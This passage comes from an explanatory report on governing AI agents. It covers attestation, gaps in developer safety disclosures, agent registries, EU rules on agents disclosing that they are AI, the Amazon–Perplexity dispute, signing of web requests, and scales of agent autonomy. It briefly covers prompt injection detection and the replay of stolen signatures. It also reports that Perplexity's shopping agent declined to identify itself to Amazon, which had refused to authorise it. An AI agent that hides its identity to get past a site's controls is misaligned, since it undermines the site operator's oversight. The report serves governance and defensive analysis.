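A more ambitious check would run while the agent works. Chan and colleagues imagine a trusted third party that reads an agent's history for signs of prompt injection and, if it finds none, adds a certificate to the agent's ID. This would help a supplier worried about hijacked agents, but the certifier would see everything the user had shared with the agent. They suggest behavioural tests of the agent as a possible alternative.

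Language models can do some of the checking. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested nine of them on the 310 real cards, 28 of which annotators had labelled suspicious or malicious. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 and wrongly flagged 5% of the benign cards. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged nearly half of the benign ones, which would make it useless for screening cards automatically. The models check for manipulative wording and inconsistencies within a card, so a plausible, well-written lie about past incidents would probably get past all nine.

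*Cartograph* (2026) proposes a system for helping agents find tools in which the operator writes and signs a card describing what each tool server does. The operator may use the publisher's own description only as a hint, so a publisher can no longer put a sentence like Einstein's directly into an agent's input. Each card also carries a timestamp and a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the tool's technical definition, so the operator can detect when the definition has changed. The paper calls this "operator-attested", but the description still rests on the operator's word alone.

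Attestation in the stricter sense is evidence, from something other than the agent, of which software is running. Typically a chip computes a hash of the program as it loads and signs the result with a key built into the hardware. Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that such methods may be needed to establish where an agent came from. If the hash matched the one the vendor publishes for its current version, a supplier would know that this exact program was running on a machine with a genuine chip of that type.

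Attestation would not show whether the program was any good. It would also not detect prompt injection, because the malicious instruction arrives as data and leaves the program unchanged. And it may not cover the whole agent. If the purchasing agent's harness runs on the company's server while the model runs on the vendor's, the company's chip can attest only to the harness.

Attestation and an auditor's certificate therefore work best together, because the certificate covers how one version behaved in a test and attestation shows which version is running today. If the auditor publishes the hash of the version it tested, a supplier can check that the same version is now placing orders. In the sample record, this check would automatically reveal the mismatch between versions 4.1 and 4.2. Neither method helps with the contact entry, for which the best test is still to ring the number.

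### What developers disclose

The 2025 AI Agent Index is the best evidence of how much of such a record an outsider can fill in. Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidate products and kept 30: 12 chat applications with tools, 5 agents that operate a browser or a whole device, and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. They tried to complete 45 fields for each product, or 1,350 in all. Seven authors each took certain categories of field across all the products, and a second person reviewed every entry. They used public documents, websites and demonstrations, and ran no experiments. The cut-off date was 31 December 2025.

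The records for the 30 agents had no information in 227 of their 1,350 fields (17%), but the share was much higher for safety, where 135 of 240 fields were empty (56%). Developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. Business platforms had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety fields empty, compared with 44% for chat applications. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields. The products from Manus and Moonshot AI had information in one each.

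Developers were more willing to publish what their agents do well. Nine of the agents had published capability benchmark results, often without any safety evaluation. A system card for the underlying model alone is a poor substitute for one about the agent itself, which only four agents had: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One of the paper's case studies gives the number as two.)

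An empty field means that the researchers found no public information. The developer may still have tested the agent thoroughly, but a business deciding whether to let the agent into its systems cannot tell from the record whether it did. Some disclosures also contain less than they seem to. HubSpot's Breeze had undergone third-party penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break into a system, but HubSpot had published neither the method nor the results.

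The Index is skewed towards large companies and popular products, leaves out specialised agents, and may miss documents in languages other than English and Mandarin. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% replied at all and only four of the 30 gave substantive comments, so some errors probably remain. The figures are almost a year old, and many of these products have changed since.

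Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting appears insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. Their evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second, because it shows that developers publish little about safety when they don't have to, but can't show that they would report accurately under a legal duty. For example, a required field would count as complete even if it said only "tested, no significant issues".

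### The case for a public registry

An agent registry is an authoritative store of agents' identifiers, capabilities and related records, in roughly the sense used in *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025). Companies already keep private ones. No public registry covers agents in general, and A2A does not define one, so a company that wants a catalogue of other people's agents has to build or buy it. *AgentHub* (2025) reviewed the Agent Name Service, the NANDA Index, a registry of tool servers and several marketplaces resembling app stores. It concluded that their features are necessary but not sufficient for a registry where people can look up agents and their components.

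The strongest reason to want a registry is that outsiders could find the person responsible for an agent. The gym could look up the assistant's identifier and contact its deployer, provided the assistant had shown the identifier. A registry would also help when an agent misbehaves in many places at once. A website can block a faulty agent's token, but the agent can carry on elsewhere. If every website reported the same identifier, the deployer would see the pattern and could shut the agent down. And if a vendor discovered a flaw in version 4.2, it could use the registry to find which companies to warn, as manufacturers use serial numbers to recall faulty products.

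*Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that without information about agents in use, governments cannot tell whether their rules work, and consumers are unlikely to trust agents with anything important. This is a persuasive case for collecting the information, but a weaker one for publishing all of it.

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some entries private. A full record for the purchasing agent would show competitors which suppliers Harbour Foods uses and how it has automated its buying. It would also show attackers that the agent has a payment card and runs on a model version they may know how to trick. Staufer and colleagues judged this danger acceptable in their own work because they reported only what was already public about major products. That reasoning would not apply to a compulsory registry, whose purpose would be to disclose information that companies have not published.

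Disclosure poses a greater privacy risk to individuals than to companies. An identifier that a personal assistant shows to every shop and website could be used to track its owner across the internet, as cookies are now. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could force a deployer to reveal the user linked to an ID.

The most serious practical objection may be the work of keeping records current. The Index needed seven annotators for 30 products, and it described each product only once. A registry of instances would need a new entry for every session. Even a registry of deployed agents would depend on thousands of companies updating their entries each time they changed a model or a tool, and the sample record has seven entries that would go out of date. The worst offenders also wouldn't register. A scammer can run a freely downloadable model on a private computer, with no deployer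 to issue an ID. Honest people who run their own agents would need an easy way to get an ID, and Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, which automated issuing security certificates for websites.

Most of these objections weaken if different readers see different fields. A public entry could be limited to the identifier, the deployer, a working contact and whether the record is still valid. These fields change slowly and reveal little about a business, although a private individual's name would need more protection. A supplier could see the spending limit when it receives an order, and a regulator could see test results and incidents in confidence. But safety testing would stay out of public view, and this is the area where the Index found the least public information.

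Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs for now, starting where agents can do the most damage, such as in large financial transactions. They would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps with a cap on the number of requests. By that standard, an agent that spends up to $500 on paper and toner needs little more than a deployer the supplier can telephone.

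## Must an agent tell websites and people that it is an agent?

A disclosure record doesn't help an outsider who doesn't know an agent is present. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has generally required an agent that deals directly with a person to disclose that it is an AI. There is no equally clear rule on disclosure to websites, and in the United States an appeals court has sided with the maker of a shopping agent that did not identify itself to Amazon.

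An agent can disclose three different facts: that it is an AI, which agent it is, and for whom it is acting. Suppose the purchasing agent emails a salesperson at an office supplier to ask for a discount. If it discloses only that it is an AI, the salesperson may check the details more carefully but won't know whom to invoice. If it discloses only that the buyer is Harbour Foods, the salesperson may assume that a person there is reading the replies. The agent's identifier would mean little to the salesperson, but the supplier's software could use it to recognise the agent next month.

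### What EU law requires towards people

Under Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, the provider of an AI system meant to interact directly with people must design it so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The duty therefore falls on the vendor if Harbour Foods bought its agent from one, and on Harbour Foods if it built the agent itself.

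The duty also applies to providers of free and open-source agents, and to providers outside the EU whose systems produce output used there. A private person who runs an assistant for personal errands has no duties under the Act as its deployer, but the assistant's provider still does. The duty does not apply to systems that the law authorises for police work, or where a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that they were dealing with an AI. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed parts of the Act, including some of the rules on marking AI-generated content. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, it did not postpone the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

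The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that an agent must disclose both that it is artificial and the person it acts for, because people need to know who delegated authority to it and who is accountable for the consequences. Article 50(1) mentions only the first of these. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a provider could dispute the second duty.

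The agent would clearly have to disclose that it is an agent in the email to the salesperson, since the Commission lists managing correspondence and negotiating contracts among the tasks that bring agents into contact with people. It would not have to disclose anything if an employee properly reviewed its draft and sent it as their own message, but it isn't enough that an employee could have reviewed it.

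A provider often cannot predict who its agent will interact with. Under the guidelines, the agent should then disclose that it is an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person, including someone who represents a company. It should also remind its own user of this at important steps, such as when it asks for authorisation.

The position is less clear when no person is at the other end. The guidelines exclude background calls between AI systems if the output is not meant to reach a person. The purchasing agent could therefore negotiate with a supplier's stock-keeping agent without saying that it is an agent, but not if the supplier's agent was relaying the conversation to a salesperson.

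An ordinary online checkout is neither a person nor an AI system. The guidelines mention "executing purchases" as a task in which an agent may meet people, but they define interaction as a two-way exchange with a person, so filling in a form that no one answers probably doesn't count. On that reading, the assistant that altered the gym's booking system would have had no duty under Article 50(1) to announce itself, even in the EU, because it dealt only with software.

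An agent that complies fully with Article 50(1) may still not identify itself in a way that a website can use. The provider can choose how to inform people, and a sentence at the top of an email is enough for a human reader. But a website that receives thousands of requests a minute needs a signal that its software can read and check.

### Amazon and Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has a built-in Assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's own account. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the appeals court's description of how it works. When the customer asks for an item, the Assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

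Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block it. A user-agent string is a short text that a browser or other program sends to identify itself when it requests a page. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law.

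Amazon argued that a shop may decide which software enters its customers' accounts, and that a customer's permission does not replace the shop's. To refuse agents or slow them down, a shop must be able to tell which visitors are agents. Amazon alleged that the Assistant had entered password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

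Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Law360, 2026). On this view, the Assistant is a tool that customers choose, as they choose a browser, and a shop has no more right to veto it than to veto their browser. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined Mozilla and others in a brief supporting Perplexity. Mozilla also makes a browser, so it has its own interest in how much control websites have over the software people use to visit them.

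The district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues, on 9 March 2026. Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, soon suspended the order.

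On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the judges concluded Perplexity had probably not "accessed" Amazon's computers, because the customer had done so with the Assistant's help. If Perplexity did not access them, it did not need Amazon's authorisation under this law. The court added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

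Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit went back to the district court.

The ruling does not establish a general right to shop by agent. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity* reports that the court confined its decision to the facts before it and set no broader principle for agents or for liability under other laws. The court interpreted the word "access" and did not decide whether an agent must identify itself. It also did not order Amazon to serve agents, so a shop that can detect one may still be able to turn it away.

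The judges also noted that the Assistant could not operate wholly independently and relied on the user's direction. That description fits when a customer asks Comet to find a kettle, but it applies less clearly to a purchasing agent that runs unattended and reorders printer paper every month on standing instructions. A court might not treat the employee who wrote those instructions as the one visiting the site.

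Amazon has a good argument for wanting to know when an agent is using its site, since a shop may need to limit traffic, investigate fraud or work out what went wrong with an order. But the signal Amazon wanted would also have let it exclude a competitor's product, which gave Perplexity a strong reason not to send it. Developers will probably be more willing to have their agents identify themselves if doing so doesn't get the agents blocked, and neither Article 50 nor the Ninth Circuit's ruling guarantees that.

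### How a website can recognise an agent

A user-agent string is weak evidence because any program can copy another's. Lists of internet addresses are not much better, since many companies rent computers from the same cloud provider. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has a working group, Web Bot Auth, that is developing a more reliable method.

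The group adopted a draft on 1 September 2026. It comes from Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, who work at Cloudflare and Google respectively. It uses the same kind of key pair as a signed disclosure record, but the agent signs its individual requests to a website. For the purchasing agent, the process would go as follows:

1. Harbour Foods creates the key pair and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
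2. When the agent wants a page from a supplier's site, its software gathers certain details, including the name of the supplier's site, the address where Harbour Foods publishes its keys, and the times at which the signature was made and will expire. It signs these details with the private key.
3. The agent sends the request together with the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and the address of the published keys.
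4. The supplier's site fetches the keys from that address, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and selects the one that the request specifies.
5. The site checks the signature and the expiry time. If both are in order, it can record the visit under Harbour Foods' key address, and then allow, limit or block further visits from it.

The address is the identifier, so the supplier can still recognise Harbour Foods after it replaces its keys. An impostor who copies the address cannot produce a matching signature. The supplier and Harbour Foods also need no prior arrangement, which matters for an agent that may visit hundreds of sites.

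Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether the request is authorised. It doesn't show that the visitor is an AI agent in the sense used here, because the draft covers automated traffic in general, including conventional programs that index pages for search engines. It also doesn't distinguish agents that share a key, so the draft recommends separate keys for agents that an operator wants to tell apart.

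The draft also leaves out delegation. In one of its examples, Alice's agent fetches a page through a browser running on another company's computer, and the agent and the browser each sign the request. The website can tell that the browser forwarded a request bearing the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

Signatures can also be reused. The draft lets an agent sign as little as the site's name and its own key address. Anyone who obtained such a request, perhaps from a carelessly stored log, could attach its signature to a different request to the same site until the signature expired. For example, a thief could take the signature from a request for the price of toner and use it to send an order that appeared to come from Harbour Foods. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours and that agents also sign the type of request and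 the page. Protecting the contents of an order, such as the quantity, takes a further optional step. If a thief steals the private key itself, Harbour Foods can remove the matching public key from its website, but suppliers will keep accepting the stolen key until they refresh their saved copies.

The more basic limit is that signing is voluntary. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and set up another. Meunier and Major say the method is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them, and they warn that a site can't infer anything about a sender from a missing signature. A shop could demand signatures from everyone, but ordinary browsers don't send them, so it would turn away its human customers as well.

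Web Bot Auth would therefore not have settled the dispute over Comet. Perplexity had already declined to identify the Assistant in its user-agent string, and a signature would have given Amazon a more dependable way to block it. Web Bot Auth would suit a supplier that welcomes agents and wants to give known ones faster service. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), a companion proposal, would let operators publish a card stating an agent's purpose and expected request rate. Kirazci works at Amazon, so at least some people there are interested in recognising agents for reasons other than blocking them.

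### What identification reveals about the user

An agent that identifies itself may also expose the person who sent it. Flanagan (2026), who writes on digital identity, raises this objection in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, a post about the IETF's meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan accepts that there are good reasons to identify agents, above all to establish who is liable when one overspends or leaks a secret. But different reasons call for different information, and some may not require the agent's identity.

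Flanagan's main concern is that an agent's requests can reveal more than a browsing history, because they may include what the person wants and on what terms. A browsing history might show that someone visited several airlines' websites, while instructions to an agent might show that they need a flight under a certain price that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company needs all of this information, but companies that see the same identifier could combine what they know.

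How much a signature reveals about a user depends largely on how many people share the key. If Perplexity signed every Comet request with one company key, a shop would learn from the signature only that the visitor was one of Comet's many users. Someone who runs an agent on their own computer, with their own web address and key, would in effect identify themselves to every site the agent visits. Meunier and Major recommend keys that represent a company or role rather than an individual, and they advise against long-lived unique identifiers. Yet in their example, the web address that identifies Alice's agent contains her name.

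The European Commission's guidance takes the opposite position when an agent deals with people. Read literally, it would require an assistant that phones a landlord about a flat to say whose assistant it is. A person making the same call could ask about the rent without giving a name. The landlord has good reason to want the name before signing a lease, but much less reason when the caller only wants to know whether the flat is still available.

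One reply to the privacy objection is that an agent can often prove the relevant fact without naming anyone. Flanagan notes that a service can confirm an agent's authority for a particular action without necessarily knowing who granted it. Suppose a customer's agent orders wine for collection, and the shop needs to know that the customer is an adult. A bank that has already checked the customer's age could sign a statement that contains only "over 18" and is tied to a key the agent holds. The agent would show the statement and prove that it holds the key, and the shop would learn only the customer's age bracket.

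If the agent showed the same signed statement to ten shops, they could use it to track the agent from one shop to another. The bank could prevent this by issuing a batch of statements, each with a different key, for the agent to use once each. A proposal that Pauly (2026) put to another IETF working group in February would similarly allow pseudonymous keys, which let a site check a signature without learning who the signer is. A shop could then recognise a returning agent, but if the agent used a different key at each shop, the shops could not match their records by key.

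These methods protect people who are browsing more than people who are buying. An agent that compares prices doesn't need to reveal whose it is, but one that pays by card and has goods delivered still gives the shop a name and address. Anonymity also makes it harder to hold anyone liable, and liability was Flanagan's first reason for identifying agents. The bank could keep the customer's name and release it only in a dispute, but the customer would have to trust the bank not to release it otherwise.

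## What do levels of autonomy measure?

A supplier may know that an order came from Harbour Foods' purchasing agent without knowing whether anyone at Harbour Foods looked at it first. An autonomy level should help, but there are several scales, and they grade different things. Some grade what the user does, some what an organisation permits, and some what the agent can do. Their grades are therefore not interchangeable, even though most scales run from 0 or 1 up to 4 or 5. An agent at "level 3" may need approval for every payment on one scale and for none on another.

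Many of these scales borrow their format from the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels of driving automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea further back, to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for controlling undersea machines remotely.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without its user's involvement. They name each of their five levels after the user's role at that level.

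| Level | What the agent does | What the user can still do | Example systems, as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1: operator | Helps on request, or suggests a step and waits | Plan the work, make the decisions, call on the agent or ignore it | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| L2: collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edit the plan and the agent's work, divide up the tasks, take control at any point | OpenAI's Operator |
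| L3: consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for the user's expertise and preferences | Answer questions, give direction, pause the agent and request changes | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot Agent |
| L4: approver | Works alone until it gets stuck, needs something such as a password, or reaches a consequential step | Approve or reject, and choose beforehand which steps need approval | Devin, Manus |
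| L5: observer | Plans and does everything, and finds its own way round obstacles | Read the activity log and press an emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

They imagine asking an agent at each level to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release. At L1, the user decides to read reports first and look at data later, while the agent suggests search terms. At L2, the agent drafts a plan, but the user rewrites it and takes on the data analysis. At L3, a user who dislikes the plan has to ask the agent to change it. At L4, the agent shows the plan only to keep the user informed. It later proposes a bulleted report and asks the user to confirm, whereas an L3 agent might have asked what the user wanted from the report. At L5, the agent delivers a finished report without asking anything.

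The user loses some control at each higher level. At L3 the user may be unable to take over the work, at L4 they no longer steer it, and at L5 they can't reject an individual step without stopping the agent altogether. However, the levels don't measure how much those steps matter. Voyager, for example, is placed at L5 even though it only plays the video game Minecraft.

Feng and colleagues count anyone or anything that issues the initial request as the "user", including another agent. If the purchasing agent directs every move of a sub-agent that reads catalogues, the sub-agent is at L1 even when no person is watching either of them. A low level on this scale therefore does not guarantee close human supervision.

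### Singapore's four degrees

IMDA cites Feng and colleagues' levels but describes four degrees of involvement, and in its version the overseer is always human:

- **Agent proposes, human operates.** A person reviews and approves every action.
- **Agent and human collaborate.** The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as making a payment, and the person can take over or pause it at any time.
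- **Agent operates, human approves.** The agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount.
- **Agent operates, human observes.** The agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

The "collaborate" degree seems to merge L2 and L3, because the person may either take over the work or pause the agent and request a change.

IMDA considers both human involvement and the agent's instructions when describing autonomy. An agent that must follow a detailed procedure has less autonomy than one that may use its own judgement. For example, an agent that orders the same box of paper from the same supplier every month, with nobody checking, has the least human involvement of the four degrees but almost nothing to decide. The four degrees alone would not distinguish it from an agent that is also unchecked but chooses its own suppliers.

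### Permission and capability at ExxonMobil

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, use two scales, one for what an organisation permits and one for what the agent can do. They work at ExxonMobil and wrote the framework for the company's own reviews. The levels of allowed autonomy are:

- **A1, "hands on".** The agent carries out one bounded task each time a person calls it.
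- **A2, "instructions on".** The agent gives advice, and people take all the actions.
- **A3, "eyes on".** The agent carries out tasks of several steps under supervision. Its actions need approval, unless they are reversible or the company has some other way to limit the harm.
- **A4, "mind on".** People set the goal and the limits beforehand and remain available for exceptions, but they don't approve individual steps, even irreversible ones.
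- **A5, "mind off".** People set policies, and the agent makes and carries out decisions at the scale of the organisation.

The five capability levels (C1 to C5) parallel the permission levels (A1 to A5). A C1 system can recognise patterns or do simple reasoning when called, and a C2 system can reason well enough to help people decide. A C3 system can plan and use tools to complete a task that a person has defined. A C4 system can work out the tasks itself from a goal, and a C5 system can run a whole operation, monitoring and adapting as it goes. A system's permission level may not exceed its capability level, so a C3 system may go no higher than A3, and only 15 of the 25 possible pairs are allowed.

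A higher level of allowed autonomy does not always let an agent do more. An employee could call an A1 agent to place one particular order, but an A2 agent may only advise. If the definitions are taken literally, an agent that moved up from A1 to A2 would lose the power to spend money.

A3 also mixes supervision with reversibility. An agent that orders goods without approval while an employee watches could qualify for A3 if the supplier accepts cancellations, but would belong at A4 if the supplier doesn't. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) avoids this by grading autonomy and operational reach on separate five-level scales. It puts reversibility under reach, because an employee's approval doesn't affect whether the supplier will take the goods back.

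### A scale for trading agents

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, defines five levels for software that trades in financial markets:

- **A0.** The agent only observes.
- **A1.** It analyses, recommends and drafts proposals, but cannot itself cause a consequential effect.
- **A2.** It takes consequential actions only after a person approves them or it receives equivalent outside confirmation.
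- **A3.** It takes consequential actions by itself within set bounds.
- **A4.** It does the same and may also delegate limited authority to other agents.

Shajari does not present these levels as universal. The scheme adjusts an agent's authority as the evidence supporting that authority changes. The autonomy level is one of eleven components of authority, which also include permitted actions, financial limits, approval requirements and rights to delegate. An A3 agent may therefore be allowed to trade only three named shares and still need a person's approval for any order above $20,000.

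This makes the level hard to interpret by itself. "A3" means that the agent can act alone within its bounds, but the other components specify those bounds. Some components also overlap. Delegation has its own entry, but the right to delegate is also the only difference between A3 and A4.

### One agent on four scales

The purchasing agent could work in any of the four ways below. Where each way falls on the scales is a judgement, since none of the scales was written for this agent. The placements assume that the agent rates C4 for capability.

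| How the agent works | Feng and colleagues | IMDA | Zheng and colleagues | Shajari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares prices on request; the employee chooses and pays | L1 | Agent proposes, human operates | A2 | A1 |
| Chooses the goods; pays once the employee approves the order | L4 | Agent and human collaborate | A3 | A2 |
| Pays up to $500 without asking; asks for approval above that | L4 | Agent operates, human approves | A4 | A3 |
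| Pays up to $500 and never asks; the employee can only read the log or switch it off | L5 | Agent operates, human observes | A4 | A3 |

The two scales that use the letter A are probably the most dangerous to confuse. Suppose Harbour Foods asks a vendor for an A2 agent, meaning one that only gives advice. If the vendor uses Shajari's scale, it could supply an agent that holds a payment card and pays whenever an employee clicks "approve". On Zheng and colleagues' scale, the employee would normally approve each payment at A3, but on Shajari's the agent could pay on its own at that level.

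A single scale can also miss a change that matters to the company. When Harbour Foods stops requiring approval for orders under $500, the agent moves up a grade on three of the scales but stays at L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. At L4, the user chooses which steps need approval, so the level covers both an agent that asks before every payment and one that asks only before the largest.

An agent that asks before every payment is at L4, the second-highest of Feng and colleagues' levels, if the employee only approves or rejects. If the employee could also edit the basket, the agent would be closer to L2. IMDA, however, gives approval before a payment as an example of collaboration, its second-lowest degree.

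The agent that never asks does not fit A4 well on Zheng and colleagues' scale. It has nobody to turn to when something goes wrong, which resembles A5, but its C4 rating rules A5 out. A5 also describes decisions at the scale of an organisation, whereas this agent buys toner. Independence and importance rise together on the scale, as they often do in a company, but an agent can have one without the other.

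### Can developers set autonomy independently of capability?

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a decision that developers make, separate from capability. Their research example supports this in principle, because the model, tools and computer are the same at all five levels.

ExxonMobil supplies two real cases. One system finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Zheng and colleagues rate it C4, but the company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt data that other systems use. They say the company could also run it at A2 without reassessing its capability. The other system helps engineers with oil-field operations that generate about 20,000 field reports a year. They rate it C3, but it may only advise, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well. These cases show that a company can limit a capable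 agent's autonomy, but the paper gives no comparison to show how many errors this prevented.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) adds evidence about how people use agents. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asks for approval before each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval, and experienced users do so more often. Among the longest sessions, the time it worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concludes that better models were not the only cause. If that is right, autonomy is partly the users' choice and not only a decision by developers.

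Capability still limits the choice, because removing every approval step from an agent that cannot plan will not make it able to do the job. Zheng and colleagues build this limit into their ceiling, perhaps too rigidly. Feng and colleagues' calculator agent, which runs unsupervised, would probably rate C1, which would cap it at A1, the lowest level of permission. Zheng and colleagues say elsewhere that a company may give a less capable system more freedom within a tight scope, but their table of ceilings does not allow for this.

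A lower level of autonomy can require more skill from the agent. An L3 agent has to identify when the user's opinion would help, and an L4 agent has to recognise a consequential step before taking it. Feng and colleagues list both as open problems. The approval step depends on the model's judgement if the company tells the agent to "ask about unusual orders", but not if the payment system blocks every order until the employee approves it.

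Mirsky's scale, which runs from L0 to L5, treats knowing when to hand over control as part of autonomy. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent reaches L3 only if it can recognise that a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person. The agents in that study sent emails, managed files and ran commands, but they appeared to be at L2 because they could not reliably tell when to defer to their owners. Better judgement about when to defer would raise an agent's level even if its developers gave it no additional freedom.

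Other researchers define autonomy as a kind of capability. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) measures it by how complex a task an agent can reliably complete without human help. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Under this definition, a developer cannot choose an agent's autonomy independently of its capability.

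Feng and colleagues propose a test of autonomy that comes close to this, called an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it is at L5. If not, the evaluators repeat the tasks with increasing help from a user, starting with simple approvals, until it passes. The agent's level depends on the least help it needs to pass.

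Suppose the threshold is 90 correct orders out of 100. With one model, the purchasing agent gets 95 right on its own and rates L5. With a cheaper model, it gets 80 right on its own, 84 when an employee can approve or reject orders, and 93 when the employee also answers questions about preferences, so it rates L3. Yet Harbour Foods could run both models in the same software, with the same buttons for the employee. If the evaluators lowered the threshold to 80, both versions would rate L5.

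The test would detect an approval step that the software enforces, because the agent could not complete an order without approval. The test therefore measures a mixture of how the developers built the agent and how good the agent is. To grade the design alone, an evaluator could check which controls the user has and whether those controls work. This would fit Feng and colleagues' definition better than a pass rate does.

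### What a single number leaves out

Even a well-defined level of autonomy describes only one property of an agent. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) instead grade each agent from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Autonomy runs from A.0, for a system that acts only as its principal dictates, to A.5, for one that needs no oversight. Efficacy is how much the agent can affect its surroundings, goal complexity is how complex its goals can be, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle.

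AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, receives the same autonomy grade as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. That grade, A.3, is for systems that do most tasks independently but need some input from people. On the other three properties, AlphaGo scores 1, 2 and 1, while Claude scores 3, 4 and 3. A rule for every agent at A.3 would apply equally to a program confined to a board game and one that can operate a web browser.

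Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that each property matters for a different part of governance. Autonomy indicates how much oversight an agent needs, and efficacy indicates how much harm it could do. Goal complexity affects how easily anyone can check the agent's work. A person can compare a summary with the original document, but a plan that will take months to unfold is harder to judge.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy grade combines how much an agent can change with whether its surroundings are simulated, physical, or reachable only through people. It therefore has the same weakness as the single numbers they want to improve on. An agent with full control of a simulated world and one with slight control over physical objects both get E.3. The purchasing agent is hard to grade because it can spend real money without touching anything physical or going through a person. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel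 call their grades heuristics and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility might need to be added.

Engin and Hand (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Categories*, argue that fixed categories also miss change over time. They propose tracking three properties: who makes the decisions, how independently the system runs, and who is responsible for the results. Two banks, for example, might each use a fraud detector that scans transactions without supervision. One detector flags suspicious payments for staff to review, and the other declines them itself. Both run equally independently, but the second has much more authority and needs stronger safeguards.

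Authority can also shift without anyone changing a setting. Engin and Hand describe credit-scoring tools that were meant to support human reviewers but came to make the decisions in practice, because the reviewers increasingly deferred to them. The same could happen at Harbour Foods. An employee might correct one basket in five during the first month and none by the sixth, while still clicking "approve" on every order. The agent may have improved, or the employee may have stopped reading the orders. Either way, the agent's level would be the same on all four scales. Engin and Hand suggest monitoring how often people override a system, which would at least show the company that something had changed.

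Feng and colleagues argue that an agent that can earn money entirely by itself poses similar risks to one that needs a user's approval first, if the user only has to click a button to approve.

### The case for a few grades

One argument for levels is that whoever decides whether an agent may be used needs something simpler than a full profile. Four properties with six grades each allow 1,296 profiles. A company could not write a separate rule for each, so it would have to group them, and those groups would be levels.

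Zheng and colleagues argue for levels on practical grounds. The people who review agents at ExxonMobil include lawyers, risk specialists and engineers, and they will apply a scheme inconsistently or ignore it if they find it too complicated. The levels also need to stay the same for years while models change every few months, so Zheng and colleagues define them by observable behaviour and decision-making authority rather than benchmark scores. In their experience, five levels are enough to separate the cases that matter, though they accept that other organisations may want more or fewer.

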